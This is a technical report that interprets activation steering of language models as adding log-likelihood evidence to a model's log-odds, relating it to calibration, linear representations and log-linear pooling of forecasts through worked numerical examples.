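# Activation steering as adding log-likelihood evidence to a language model's beliefs

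## Steering vectors, log-odds and calibration

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. A well-chosen steering vector can make the text friendlier, turn it toward a topic or switch its language. The property the researcher wants to change, such as a persona, a sentiment or a language, is called the concept.

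One account of activation steering treats adding a steering vector to a model's activations as adding evidence. Under Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new information, an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a factor that does not depend on the prior odds. On this account, a steering vector does the same to the odds a model gives to a concept. If so, steering strength has a natural unit, and older results on weighing evidence and combining forecasts bear on how strongly to steer and when to trust a steered model's probabilities.

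### From prompt to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first replaces each token with a vector. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 1,600 entries. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. The layer adds its results to the vector already at each position, so each position carries a running sum through the stack. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Its value at a particular layer and position is the activation vector h.

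After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and compares it with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a single score, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Adding a constant c to one token's logit multiplies its odds against all the others by exp(c). Steering usually adds a vector many layers before the logits are computed, though, and the layers in between may distort its effect.

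A concept such as "friendly" rarely corresponds to a single token, so researchers estimate its probability in one of two ways. They either sample many outputs and count the share that express the concept, or fit a linear probe, a logistic classifier that turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability. Either number can serve as the model's belief in the concept, where "belief" doesn't imply consciousness.

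### Adding a vector

In symbols, steering replaces h with

h + m·v

where v is the steering vector and m is the coefficient, a number that the researcher chooses. (Papers also write it as c, α or λ.) A positive coefficient pushes toward the concept, a negative one pushes away from it, and zero leaves the model alone. Doubling m doubles the displacement of h. Whether it also doubles the effect on the output is an empirical matter.

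*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest form of the method and demonstrated it on GPT-2-XL. Subramani and colleagues had found steering vectors the year before, but they had to run gradient descent for each one. Turner and colleagues needed only two prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference at the same layer while the model processed a different prompt. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

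A single pair of prompts carries a good deal besides the concept, including word length, grammar and stray associations. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs of examples, one showing a behavior and the other its opposite, such as factual and hallucinated answers. The result is a difference-of-means vector:

v = (average h on prompts with the concept) − (average h on contrasting prompts)

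The subtraction also removes a large component that has nothing to do with the prompt. Every recorded activation contains this component because the average activation at a given transformer layer is far from zero. The GreaterWrong post *understanding counterbalancing subtractions* argues that removing this component is an important part of why the contrast helps. The argument is plausible, since a component common to both averages cancels exactly, but its author had not yet tested it systematically when the post appeared.

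Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare. A coefficient of 2 on a vector of length 10 moves the activations as far as a coefficient of 20 on a vector of length 1 in the same direction. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, subtracts an average over 152 neutral words from the activation for a concept and deliberately leaves the resulting vector at its original length, so the same coefficient can move the activations by different distances for different concepts. Papers also add their vectors in different places. *Steering Awareness* adds its vector about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, at the last token of the prompt only, while Rimsky and colleagues add theirs at every position after the user's prompt. Measuring steering by its effect on the odds is appealing partly because that measure would mean the same thing in every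 setup.

### Odds and evidence

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. For a concept C and an observation e, Bayes' rule in odds form reads:

P(C | e) / P(not C | e) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(e | C) / P(e | not C)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if C is true than if C is false. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds after the observation equal the log-odds before it plus the log-likelihood ratio, all measured in nats.

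Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an anonymous letter comes from a lawyer. The odds are 1 to 4, and the log-odds are ln(0.25), or −1.39. The reader then notices a phrase that is four times as likely in a lawyer's letter as in anyone else's. This adds ln(4), or 1.39 nats, to the log-odds and brings them to zero, which is a probability of 50%.

The same 1.39 nats do very different things to the probability, depending on where it starts:

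| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −3.21 | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 20% | −1.39 | 0 | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 30 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.77 | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.98 | 99.7% | 0.7 |

Steering that shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt will therefore change the probability by many percentage points on some prompts and by almost none on others.

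Turner and colleagues made a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL and tested it at each layer. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. Converting their percentages to log-odds gives a rise from −3.9 to at least 2.2, or about 6 nats, which is equivalent to evidence about 440 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. This figure describes whole completions, in which an early mention of a bride makes later wedding-related words more likely, so the effect on any single token may be much smaller. The success rate also rose up to layer 6 and then fell, so a figure in nats applies only to a particular combination of vector, coefficient and layer.

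Turner and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave to about half a million tokens across 500 documents. The tokens that gained most were mainly about weddings. Those that lost most had no obvious theme, and their log-probabilities changed less. Real evidence that a document concerns a wedding should produce roughly this pattern, because it makes a few words much more likely and the rest slightly less likely. But the match is loose, and many other mechanisms would produce the same pattern.

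Log-likelihood ratios add only when the observations are independent given the hypothesis. If a second reader reports the same phrase in the same letter, the report adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 50%. Adding another 1.39 nats would wrongly raise it to 80%.

### Calibration

That 80% is overconfident. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is a standard measure of the mismatch. Forecasts are grouped into bins (say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean forecast and its actual frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. A person who always says 80% about things that are true half the time has an expected calibration error of 0.30.

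A forecast can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. The logarithmic score takes this into account. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. The constant 20% forecast averages −0.50. A second forecaster who says 5% on half the days and 35% on the other half, and is right about both frequencies, averages −0.42. Stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The person who double-counted the letter's phrasing, and said 80% where 50% was right, loses an average of 0.22 nats per case.

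Language models are trained on this same score, applied to the next token. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the negative average logarithmic score. Turner and colleagues used it to test the wedding vector on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". Steering lowered perplexity on the wedding-related sentences and left it about the same on the others. In Bayesian terms, which are this report's interpretation and not theirs, the vector acted as evidence that the text concerned weddings, and it improved predictions when that was true. It seems to have done little harm on the other sentences, which is slightly surprising because misleading evidence should make predictions worse. The coefficient in this test was only 1, so the evidence from the text itself may have outweighed the vector's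 effect.

Measuring calibration requires something to compare probabilities with. Researchers can check the answers to factual questions, but no outside fact determines how probable a persona or mood should have been. At most, they can compare a probe's reading with an independent rating of the text, and probes can fail even that comparison. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks a model's beliefs about concepts such as happiness and sadness as a story unfolds, found that its probes' predictions were miscalibrated at first. A probe that overstates all log-odds by 50% will also report a 2-nat shift from steering as 3 nats.

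### What would confirm or refute the proposal

The proposal is that adding m·v to a model's activations changes its log-odds for the concept by a fixed number of nats. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) presents a version of this, but treats the shift as a change in the model's prior. The statistical literature is relevant because some rules for pooling forecasts also add log-probabilities.

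The fixed shift is a theorem in at least one idealized setting. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes a simplified language model in which the steering vector acts linearly on the logits. Steering this model multiplies each token's probability by exp(α·M) and then rescales the results to sum to one. Here α is the coefficient, and M depends on the token and on the contrasting prompts used to build the vector, but not on the prompt the model is answering. Real transformers have nonlinear layers between the injection and the logits, so the claim needs testing there.

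The most direct test is to steer many prompts that start from different probabilities, using the same vector and coefficient, and plot log-odds after steering against log-odds before. The evidence account predicts a straight line with a slope of one, raised by a constant amount. For example, a prompt that goes from 20% to 50% and another that goes from 50% to 80% have both moved by 1.39 nats, which fits the account. If the second reaches only 60%, it has moved by 0.41 nats, and the account fails for that pair. In its simplest form, the account also predicts that doubling the coefficient doubles the shift. If the shift levels off or reverses as the coefficient grows, the account holds only over a limited range of coefficients.

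Some findings seem to conflict with the idea that steering adds a fixed shift to the log-odds. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that steering works on average, but that the size of its effect varies across samples and that it is unreliable for many target behaviors. Some of this variation could come from the choice of scale, as the table above illustrates. But scale can't explain a prompt that moves in the wrong direction, because a fixed positive shift in log-odds can't lower a probability.

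Side effects are harder to interpret. *Stories in Space* reports that steering toward sadness also changed the model's belief in anger. Real evidence would often do this too, because learning that a character is sad gives someone some reason to revise their opinion about whether the character is angry. The change counts against the view that steering acts as evidence only if it is larger than the usual association between the two emotions would justify, or in the opposite direction.

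Even if steering shifted the log-odds by a perfectly constant amount, the model could still be miscalibrated. The shift would add to the log-odds as evidence does, but its size would depend on a coefficient the researcher chose. The correct weight of real evidence depends on how much more likely the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. If a researcher adds 3 nats toward an answer when the available information warrants only 1, the model will be overconfident.

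## How an added vector changes the odds of an output

The number of nats a steering vector adds to an output's log-odds depends partly on where in the network the researcher adds the vector. Simple algebra is enough to calculate the number if the vector is added just before the logits, but adding it in an earlier layer requires an assumption about how the remaining layers use the activation. In a model simple enough to solve exactly, researchers can trace the shift to the prompts that produced the vector.

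### At the final layer

A token's logit is the inner product of the last activation vector h with the token's stored output vector u. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) The log-odds between two tokens a and b are the difference between their logits:

ln [p(a) / p(b)] = h·(u(a) − u(b))

Replacing h with h + m·v adds one term:

shift = m × v·(u(a) − u(b))

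The shift doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every prompt, and doubling m doubles it.

Suppose activations have only two entries, u(queen) − u(king) is (2, −1), and the steering vector is (1, 0.5). Their inner product is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so steering with a coefficient of 1 adds 1.5 nats in favor of "queen". A prompt with activation (0, 1) starts at log-odds of −1, which means a 27% chance of "queen" if the next word is one of the two. Steering raises the log-odds to 0.5 and the chance to 62%. For a prompt with activation (−1, 1), the same steering raises the log-odds from −3 to −1.5 and the chance from about 5% to 18%.

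This result applies to the odds between two tokens. The odds of "queen" against all other words combined can shift by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose the vector raises "queen" by 1.5 nats and "monarch" by 1 nat, both relative to "king". The log-odds of "queen" then rise by about 1.5 nats where "king" is the main alternative, but by only about 0.5 where "monarch" is.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, extended the algebra from tokens to concepts. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king/queen and the French roi/reine for gender. If the output-vector differences of all these pairs point the same way, a single direction gives the log-odds for every pair, up to a positive multiplier that can vary by pair. Adding one vector may therefore raise the log-odds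 of "queen" over "king" by 1.5 nats and those of "reine" over "roi" by a different amount.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" also proves that a vector can change one concept and leave others alone if it is perpendicular to the others' output directions. The difference between two output vectors doesn't generally meet this condition, so the paper corrects it using the covariance of the output vectors across the whole vocabulary. It tests the corrected vectors on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, with prompts such as "Long live the", where the next word should be "king". As the coefficient rose from 0 to 0.4, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" increased until "queen" became the most likely next word, while the log-odds of "King" against "king" stayed about level.

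The experiment added the vector at the last layer, where algebra guarantees the steady climb, so its real test was whether capitalization would stay unchanged. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the paper's geometric claims, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that a model has separated two concepts, although they do limit side effects whatever their origin.

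A constant difference between two logits also does little to determine where the rest of the probability goes. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) steered Google's Gemma-3-4B on a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", aiming to change the next word from "maintain" to "maintains". Adding a probe's weight vector worked, but at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to". Less probability went there when they recalculated the direction at each step from the model's current probabilities. But this method doesn't add a fixed vector, so it doesn't shift the logit difference by a fixed amount.

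### In a hidden layer

Researchers usually steer many layers earlier, where there are no output vectors to compare with the steering vector. The derivation then needs an assumption, namely that a linear probe with weights w and constant b gives the model's log-odds for the concept C:

ln [P(C | h) / P(not C | h)] = w·h + b

Adding m·v to h adds m × w·v to the log-odds, which again doesn't depend on the prompt.

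*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* derives its rule by treating each activation as a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, so that a good probe's weights line up with the concept's direction d. Adding m·d then shifts the log-odds by m times the squared length of d. Because a difference-of-means vector is only an estimate of d, the paper fits the multiplier to the model's behavior instead of calculating it.

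So far, this rule describes only the probe. Adding any vector with a positive inner product with w raises the probe's reading, even if the model's output doesn't change. The rule describes the model only if the model's later layers respond to the activation as the probe does.

With one more assumption, the size of the shift follows from the activations themselves. Suppose that activations on prompts with the concept follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around a mean μ₁, and those on contrasting prompts follow one around μ₀. Suppose too that both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely activations scatter in each direction and which entries vary together. Writing δ for μ₁ − μ₀, the log-likelihood ratio of an activation is

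ln [p(h | C) / p(h | not C)] = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)

The squared terms in h cancel because the covariances are equal, which leaves a linear function of h. This is the textbook result behind linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two classes. The ideal probe's weights are Σ⁻¹δ, while the difference-of-means vector is δ itself. Adding m·δ to the activation therefore shifts the log-odds by

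m × δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = m × D²

where D is the Mahalanobis distance, the gap between the two means measured in standard deviations. At a distance of 3, a coefficient of 1 adds 9 nats, enough to take a concept from 1% to 99%. At a distance of 1, the same coefficient adds only 1 nat, which takes 1% to less than 3%.

Nine nats is twice the evidence that a typical example of the concept provides. When D is 3, the log-likelihood ratio is −4.5 at the center of the contrasting class and +4.5 at the center of the concept's class. A coefficient of 1 moves an activation from the first center to the second. If the prompt already shows the concept, the same step raises the ratio from 4.5 to 13.5 and puts the activation three standard deviations past the center of the concept's class, where natural activations are rare.

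*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly modified D² to measure how well a steering direction separates two classes. It also notes that the difference of means, δ, points in the best direction for separating them when activations scatter equally in all directions. Otherwise, the best direction for detecting a concept differs from δ. If the two classes have different covariances, the squared terms no longer cancel, so the shift in log-odds depends on the prompt.

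An ideal observer of the activation would shift its log-odds by 9 nats. The output's log-odds would shift by the same amount only if the later layers used the activation optimally, which the calculation doesn't guarantee. A layer could contain clear information about a concept even if the rest of the network hardly used that information. Steering would then shift the probe's log-odds by 9 nats but the output's by much less.

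### Why a model's log-odds might be linear

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish three things this could mean: word pairs that differ in a concept differ by parallel vectors, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector can change it. The hidden-layer derivation uses the second as an assumption to derive the third.

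The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature they use as a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent in a circle. No single vector can move every day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

Steering requires only that the concept be represented linearly in the model and layer being steered, and this can depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes identified black and white pieces with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained the probes to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces, accuracy reached 99%.

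*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two explanations for why training would produce linear structure. It models text as generated by hidden yes-or-no concepts. A prompt such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some of these concepts, like royalty, and leaves others, like gender, for the next word to reveal.

The first explanation assumes that the model has learned the correct log-odds for gender and that these don't depend on the other concepts, as would be the case if the concepts were independent. The model must then give "king" against "queen" the same log-odds as "man" against "woman" in every prompt that leaves gender open. Each of these log-odds is the inner product of the activation h with the difference between the two words' output vectors, so both differences must have the same inner product with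 every such h. They can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these activations.

Few real concepts are independent, and in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, linear structure appeared even when the concepts depended on one another at random. They therefore offered a second explanation, based on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. When a prompt does settle the gender, the wrong word has a probability of zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds toward infinity. They proved, for a simplified version of this problem in which the prompts' vectors are held fixed, that gradient descent gradually turns the output-vector differences of all the word pairs toward the same direction.

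Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, come closer to the evidence account. They show that under certain conditions

h ≈ A × (log-probabilities of the concepts given the prompt) + constant

where A is a fixed matrix. An earlier paper, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), derives a similar link by treating next-token prediction as a form of logistic regression. If the approximation held exactly, a well-chosen steering vector would edit a concept's log-probability directly. One of the conditions, however, is that the prompt leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept. Steering is most useful when a concept is open, so the theorem is least secure where a researcher would most want to rely on it.

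A larger gap is that these proofs cover only the last layer, where the model multiplies its vector by its output vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantees of Park, Choe and Veitch and of Jiang and colleagues don't extend to earlier layers. Yet for sentiment and for making text less toxic, steering works best in the middle layers and weakens toward the last layer, the one that the best theory of linear log-odds covers.

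### A simplified trained model

The derivations so far take the steering vector as given. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* also derives what a difference-of-means vector contains, using a simplified model called the unconstrained features model. This model has no attention or feed-forward layers. Each prompt in the training data has its own freely adjustable vector h, and a matrix W turns h into logits. The paper assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its data.

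In the data, each token belongs to one concept, and each prompt contains tokens from only one concept. A token has a fixed probability after prompts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all other prompts. In the paper's example, the three concepts are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters.

The derivation has three steps. First, because W acts linearly, steering with a coefficient of α adds α times the average logits of the positive prompts and subtracts α times those of the negative prompts. Second, because training is perfect, each logit equals the log of the token's true probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, which softmax ignores. Third, exponentiating gives the steered probability of a token z:

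p(z | context) × exp(α·M(z)), rescaled to sum to one

with

M(z) = average of ln p(z | positive prompt) − average of ln p(z | negative prompt)

M(z) is the token's average log-likelihood ratio between the two sets of prompts. A token that is three times as likely after every positive prompt as after every negative one has an M of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

The paper calls M(z) the token's log-odds, and this report interprets it as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a token that is three times as likely after a positive prompt as after a negative one favors the positive prompt by the same factor, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. At a coefficient of 1, steering therefore changes the next-token probabilities as if the model had gained the evidence in an average positive prompt and lost that in an average negative one. In this model, the vector is log-likelihood evidence, but averaged rather than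 summed. Ten independent observations should count ten times as much as one, whereas a vector built from ten pairs of prompts is no stronger than one built from a single typical pair.

Even here, the concept as a whole doesn't gain a fixed number of nats. Take the three alphabets with three letters each, and suppose a letter has a probability of 1/5 after a prompt in its own alphabet and 1/15 after any other. A vector built from lowercase prompts minus uppercase ones has M = ln 3 for lowercase letters, −ln 3 for uppercase letters and 0 for Greek letters. With a coefficient of 1, the formula gives:

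| Prompt | Chance of lowercase before | Chance of lowercase after | Shift against uppercase (nats) | Shift against all other letters (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 20% | 60% | 2.20 | 1.79 |
| Greek | 20% | 47% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| Lowercase | 60% | 87% | 2.20 | 1.50 |

The first two prompts start with the same 20% chance of a lowercase letter but end up 13 points apart. The vector suppresses uppercase letters, which are the main alternatives after the uppercase prompt, but has no direct effect on Greek letters, which are the main alternatives after the Greek prompt. The shift against all other letters would be constant only if every competing token had the same M. An experiment that measures a concept against everything else can therefore find different shifts on different prompts, even if every pair of tokens follows the evidence rule exactly.

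### Where real networks differ

In a transformer, the steering vector stays in the residual stream to the end. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* writes the steered logits as

W × normalize(h + α·v + R(α))

where R(α) collects the changes that steering causes in the later layers' own contributions. Without the normalization and R(α), this would be the final-layer case again.

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard length. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to h and has the same length. With a coefficient of 1, the sum is 1.41 times as long as h, so rescaling shrinks the prompt's contribution to 71% of its original size. A coefficient of 2 shrinks it to 45% but increases the steering vector's contribution by only about a quarter, so doubling the coefficient no longer doubles the effect. Normalization also reduces the prompt's weight when the vector is added, whereas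 under Bayes' rule new evidence leaves the weight of old evidence unchanged. The paper proves that at very large coefficients the logits stop depending on the prompt.

The later layers are also nonlinear. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) treats them as one function from the activation h to the logits. For a small step, the change in the logits is roughly the coefficient times J(h)·v, where J(h) is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each logit with respect to each entry of the activation. Because the slopes depend on h, the same vector can add 2 nats on one prompt and 0.5 on another. For larger steps, the slopes change along the way, so the change in the logits is no longer proportional to the coefficient. *Why Steering Works* (2026) fits measured log-odds with a straight line multiplied by a factor that stays near one for small coefficients and then decays.

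Under strong steering, a few tokens come to dominate a real language model's output. The formula predicts that these will be the tokens with the highest M. In the steering-strength paper's experiments, this generally held when the vector was added at the final layer, but not at intermediate layers. The layers after the steered one seem to disrupt the exact link between the vector and the token evidence.

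Overlapping concept directions cause a different problem. If a second concept has probe weights w₂, steering shifts its log-odds by m × w₂·v, which is zero only if v is perpendicular to w₂. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes perpendicular directions as the ideal case, in which steering has no side effects. A space with 1,600 dimensions can hold at most 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and many researchers think that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If they do, some overlap is unavoidable, and the vector also adds evidence about other concepts, in proportions set by the geometry of the activations rather than by how those concepts are related in the world. The shift in the intended concept still doesn't vary from prompt to prompt, because w·v is a fixed number.

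## Adding vectors as a way of pooling predictions

A difference-of-means vector is computed from the model's activations on other prompts, and the model would have made a prediction from each of those activations. Steering with the vector therefore combines several predictions into one. Statisticians have long studied how to combine the forecasts of several experts, and at the output layer, steering is the same calculation as one of their standard rules.

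### Two ways to average forecasts

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If expert k gives outcome i a probability of p_k(i), and the weights w_k sum to one, the pooled forecast is

p(i) = Σ w_k × p_k(i)

A log-linear pool averages the log-probabilities instead, which is the same as multiplying powers of the probabilities:

p(i) = c × Π p_k(i)^(w_k)

The constant c makes the results sum to one. When there are only two outcomes, this amounts to averaging the experts' log-odds.

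*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) compares the linear and log-linear pools on a simple case. One expert assigns two outcomes probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%, and another assigns 50% to each. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 25% and 75%. The log-odds of the less likely outcome are −6.91 and 0, which average to −3.45, so the log-linear pool is about 3% and 97%.

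They argue that the log-linear answer makes more sense if both experts are calibrated. A calibrated expert needs very strong evidence to say 0.1%, while a forecast of 50% reflects no evidence either way. In another of their examples, one expert nearly rules out the first of three outcomes, the other nearly rules out the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. The log-linear pool gives the third outcome about 95%, while the linear pool gives it 50%.

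The log-linear pool is vulnerable to a wrongly certain expert. If one expert gives an outcome a probability of zero, the pool does too, whatever the others give. Neyman and Roughgarden show that if experts can be arbitrarily wrong, no method of learning the weights from experience is guaranteed to approach the performance of the best weights. They also give a method that approaches this performance, on average, when the experts are calibrated.

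The pools also differ in how they respond to new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely under the less likely outcome. They could pool their forecasts and then update the result, or each could update separately and then pool:

| Probability of the less likely outcome | Linear pool | Log-linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 25% | 3% |
| Pool first, then update | 77% | 24% |
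| Update first, then pool | 46% | 24% |

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating every expert on the same evidence and then pooling always gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The log-linear pool has this property when its weights sum to one. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 adds ln(10), or 2.30 nats, to every expert's log-odds, so their weighted average also rises by 2.30. If the weights summed to two, updating first would count the evidence twice.

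*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the log-linear pool with nonnegative weights that sum to one is the only rule with this property. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) credits the term "externally Bayesian" to Madansky (1964) and describes the full set of externally Bayesian rules, which is larger when the conditions are looser.

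Each pool is also the forecast that lies closest to all the experts' forecasts, under a different measure of closeness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

is the average logarithmic score, in nats, that a forecaster loses by stating Q when the true probabilities are P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* derives the two pools from the two directions of this divergence. The linear pool is the forecast q with the smallest weighted average of D(p_k‖q), and the log-linear pool is the one with the smallest weighted average of D(q‖p_k).

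A linear pool therefore suits someone who thinks that one expert has the right probabilities but doesn't know which one. They should leave some probability on anything that any expert considers likely. The reverse divergence, D(q‖p_k), is large when q puts probability on something that expert k considers nearly impossible, so the log-linear pool concentrates on outcomes that no expert has ruled out.

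### Steering as a log-linear pool

At the last layer, a token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. Logits are linear in the activation there, so adding m times a difference-of-means vector gives a steered log-probability of

ln p(i | prompt) + m × [average ln p(i | positive prompt)] − m × [average ln p(i | negative prompt)] + constant

This is a log-linear pool. The prompt has a weight of 1, the positive prompts share a weight of m, and the negative prompts share a weight of −m, so the weights sum to 1 for any m. The difference between the two averages is the M(z) of the simplified model, but here it doesn't depend on perfect training, only on recording and adding the vectors after the model's final normalization. The comparison between steering and pooling is this report's own.

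Suppose "the" is 10,000 times as likely as "aardvark" after every prompt, including the positive and negative prompts. Steering with a difference of means leaves that ratio unchanged because the weights sum to one. If a researcher instead added the average of the positive activations with a coefficient of 1 and subtracted nothing, the weights would sum to 2, which would square the ratio and make "the" 100 million times as likely as "aardvark".

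Genest's theorem doesn't allow negative weights, but it applies to probability densities over a continuous quantity. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) notes that an externally Bayesian rule for discrete distributions may have negative weights. A vocabulary is discrete, and softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the steered prediction can always be rescaled to sum to one, even with negative weights.

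The divergence result also holds when some weights are negative. As long as the weights sum to one, the weighted sum of D(q‖p_k) equals the divergence of q from the log-linear pool plus a constant. Steering at the output therefore selects the prediction that best combines closeness to the predictions from the prompt and the positive prompts with distance from those of the negative prompts.

When all weights are positive, the pooled log-odds between two tokens lie between the lowest and highest log-odds being pooled. With a negative weight, they can fall outside that range. For example, if the prompt gives a word a probability of 50%, the positive prompts 80% and the negative prompts 20%, steering with a coefficient of 1 raises it to 94%.

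Negative weights also reverse the log-linear pool's veto, so a near-zero probability in a negatively weighted distribution raises a token's pooled probability. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a thousand after the prompt and after the positive prompts, but one in a million after the negative ones. A coefficient of 1 multiplies its odds by 1,000 and raises its probability to about 50%, if the other tokens' logits stay the same. If its probability after the negative prompts were one in 100,000 instead, the steered probability would be only about 9%. Training barely penalizes a tenfold error on a token that almost never appears, but that error can greatly change the steered prediction.

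Statisticians do use negative weights. Koliander and colleagues consider several agents who share a prior and then make observations that are independent given the truth. The correct way to combine the forecasts of K such agents is to multiply them and divide by the prior K − 1 times, since otherwise the prior would count K times. For two agents, each forecast has a weight of 1 and the prior has a weight of −1, the same weights as in steering with a coefficient of 1.

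Suppose a topic has a prior probability of 20%. One agent's evidence raises it to 50% and the other's raises it to 80%. Those are likelihood ratios of 4 and 16, so together they turn odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Steering would give the same answer if the negative prompts left the topic at its prior probability. The neutral words that *Steering Awareness* subtracts are meant to provide roughly such a baseline. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" instead gives a vector that contains the evidence for the concept plus the reversed evidence against it. If the contrasting prompts pushed the topic down to 5%, the same coefficient would take it to nearly 99%.

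### Interpolation and leakage

Halfway steering shows what log-linear pooling does to actual predictions. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues take the last-layer activations of two prompts and move in a straight line from one to the other. A point at a fraction t of the way is a log-linear pool with weights 1 − t and t. They compare this path with a straight line in what they call dual coordinates. The dual coordinates of an activation are the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

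φ(h) = Σ p(i | h) × u(i)

Interpolating in these coordinates gives a linear mixture of the two predictions. A softmax layer with far more tokens than dimensions can't produce every mixture exactly. When it can't, the path gives the closest prediction the layer can produce.

The experiments tested both kinds of interpolation on Gemma-3-4B and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images and applies softmax to a set of images instead of words. Halfway along the straight line between "a black dog" and "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog became much more probable than it was at either end. Halfway along the dual path, the probability was spread over pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs. The language model behaved similarly. Between a context where the next word should be "Paris" and one where it should be "Berlin", the straight line made both city names less probable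 and favored words such as "the" and "called", which could follow either context.

A halfway point on the straight line can therefore be dominated by something that neither prompt made especially likely. Something similar happens when a researcher adds the weight vector of a linear probe to an activation. Take the prompt "He is my", and suppose that the probe for female words lowers the logit of "father" by 2 per unit of coefficient, raises that of "mother" by 2, and doesn't affect "friend":

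| Coefficient | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 23.6% | 63.9% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 72.7% | 26.6% |

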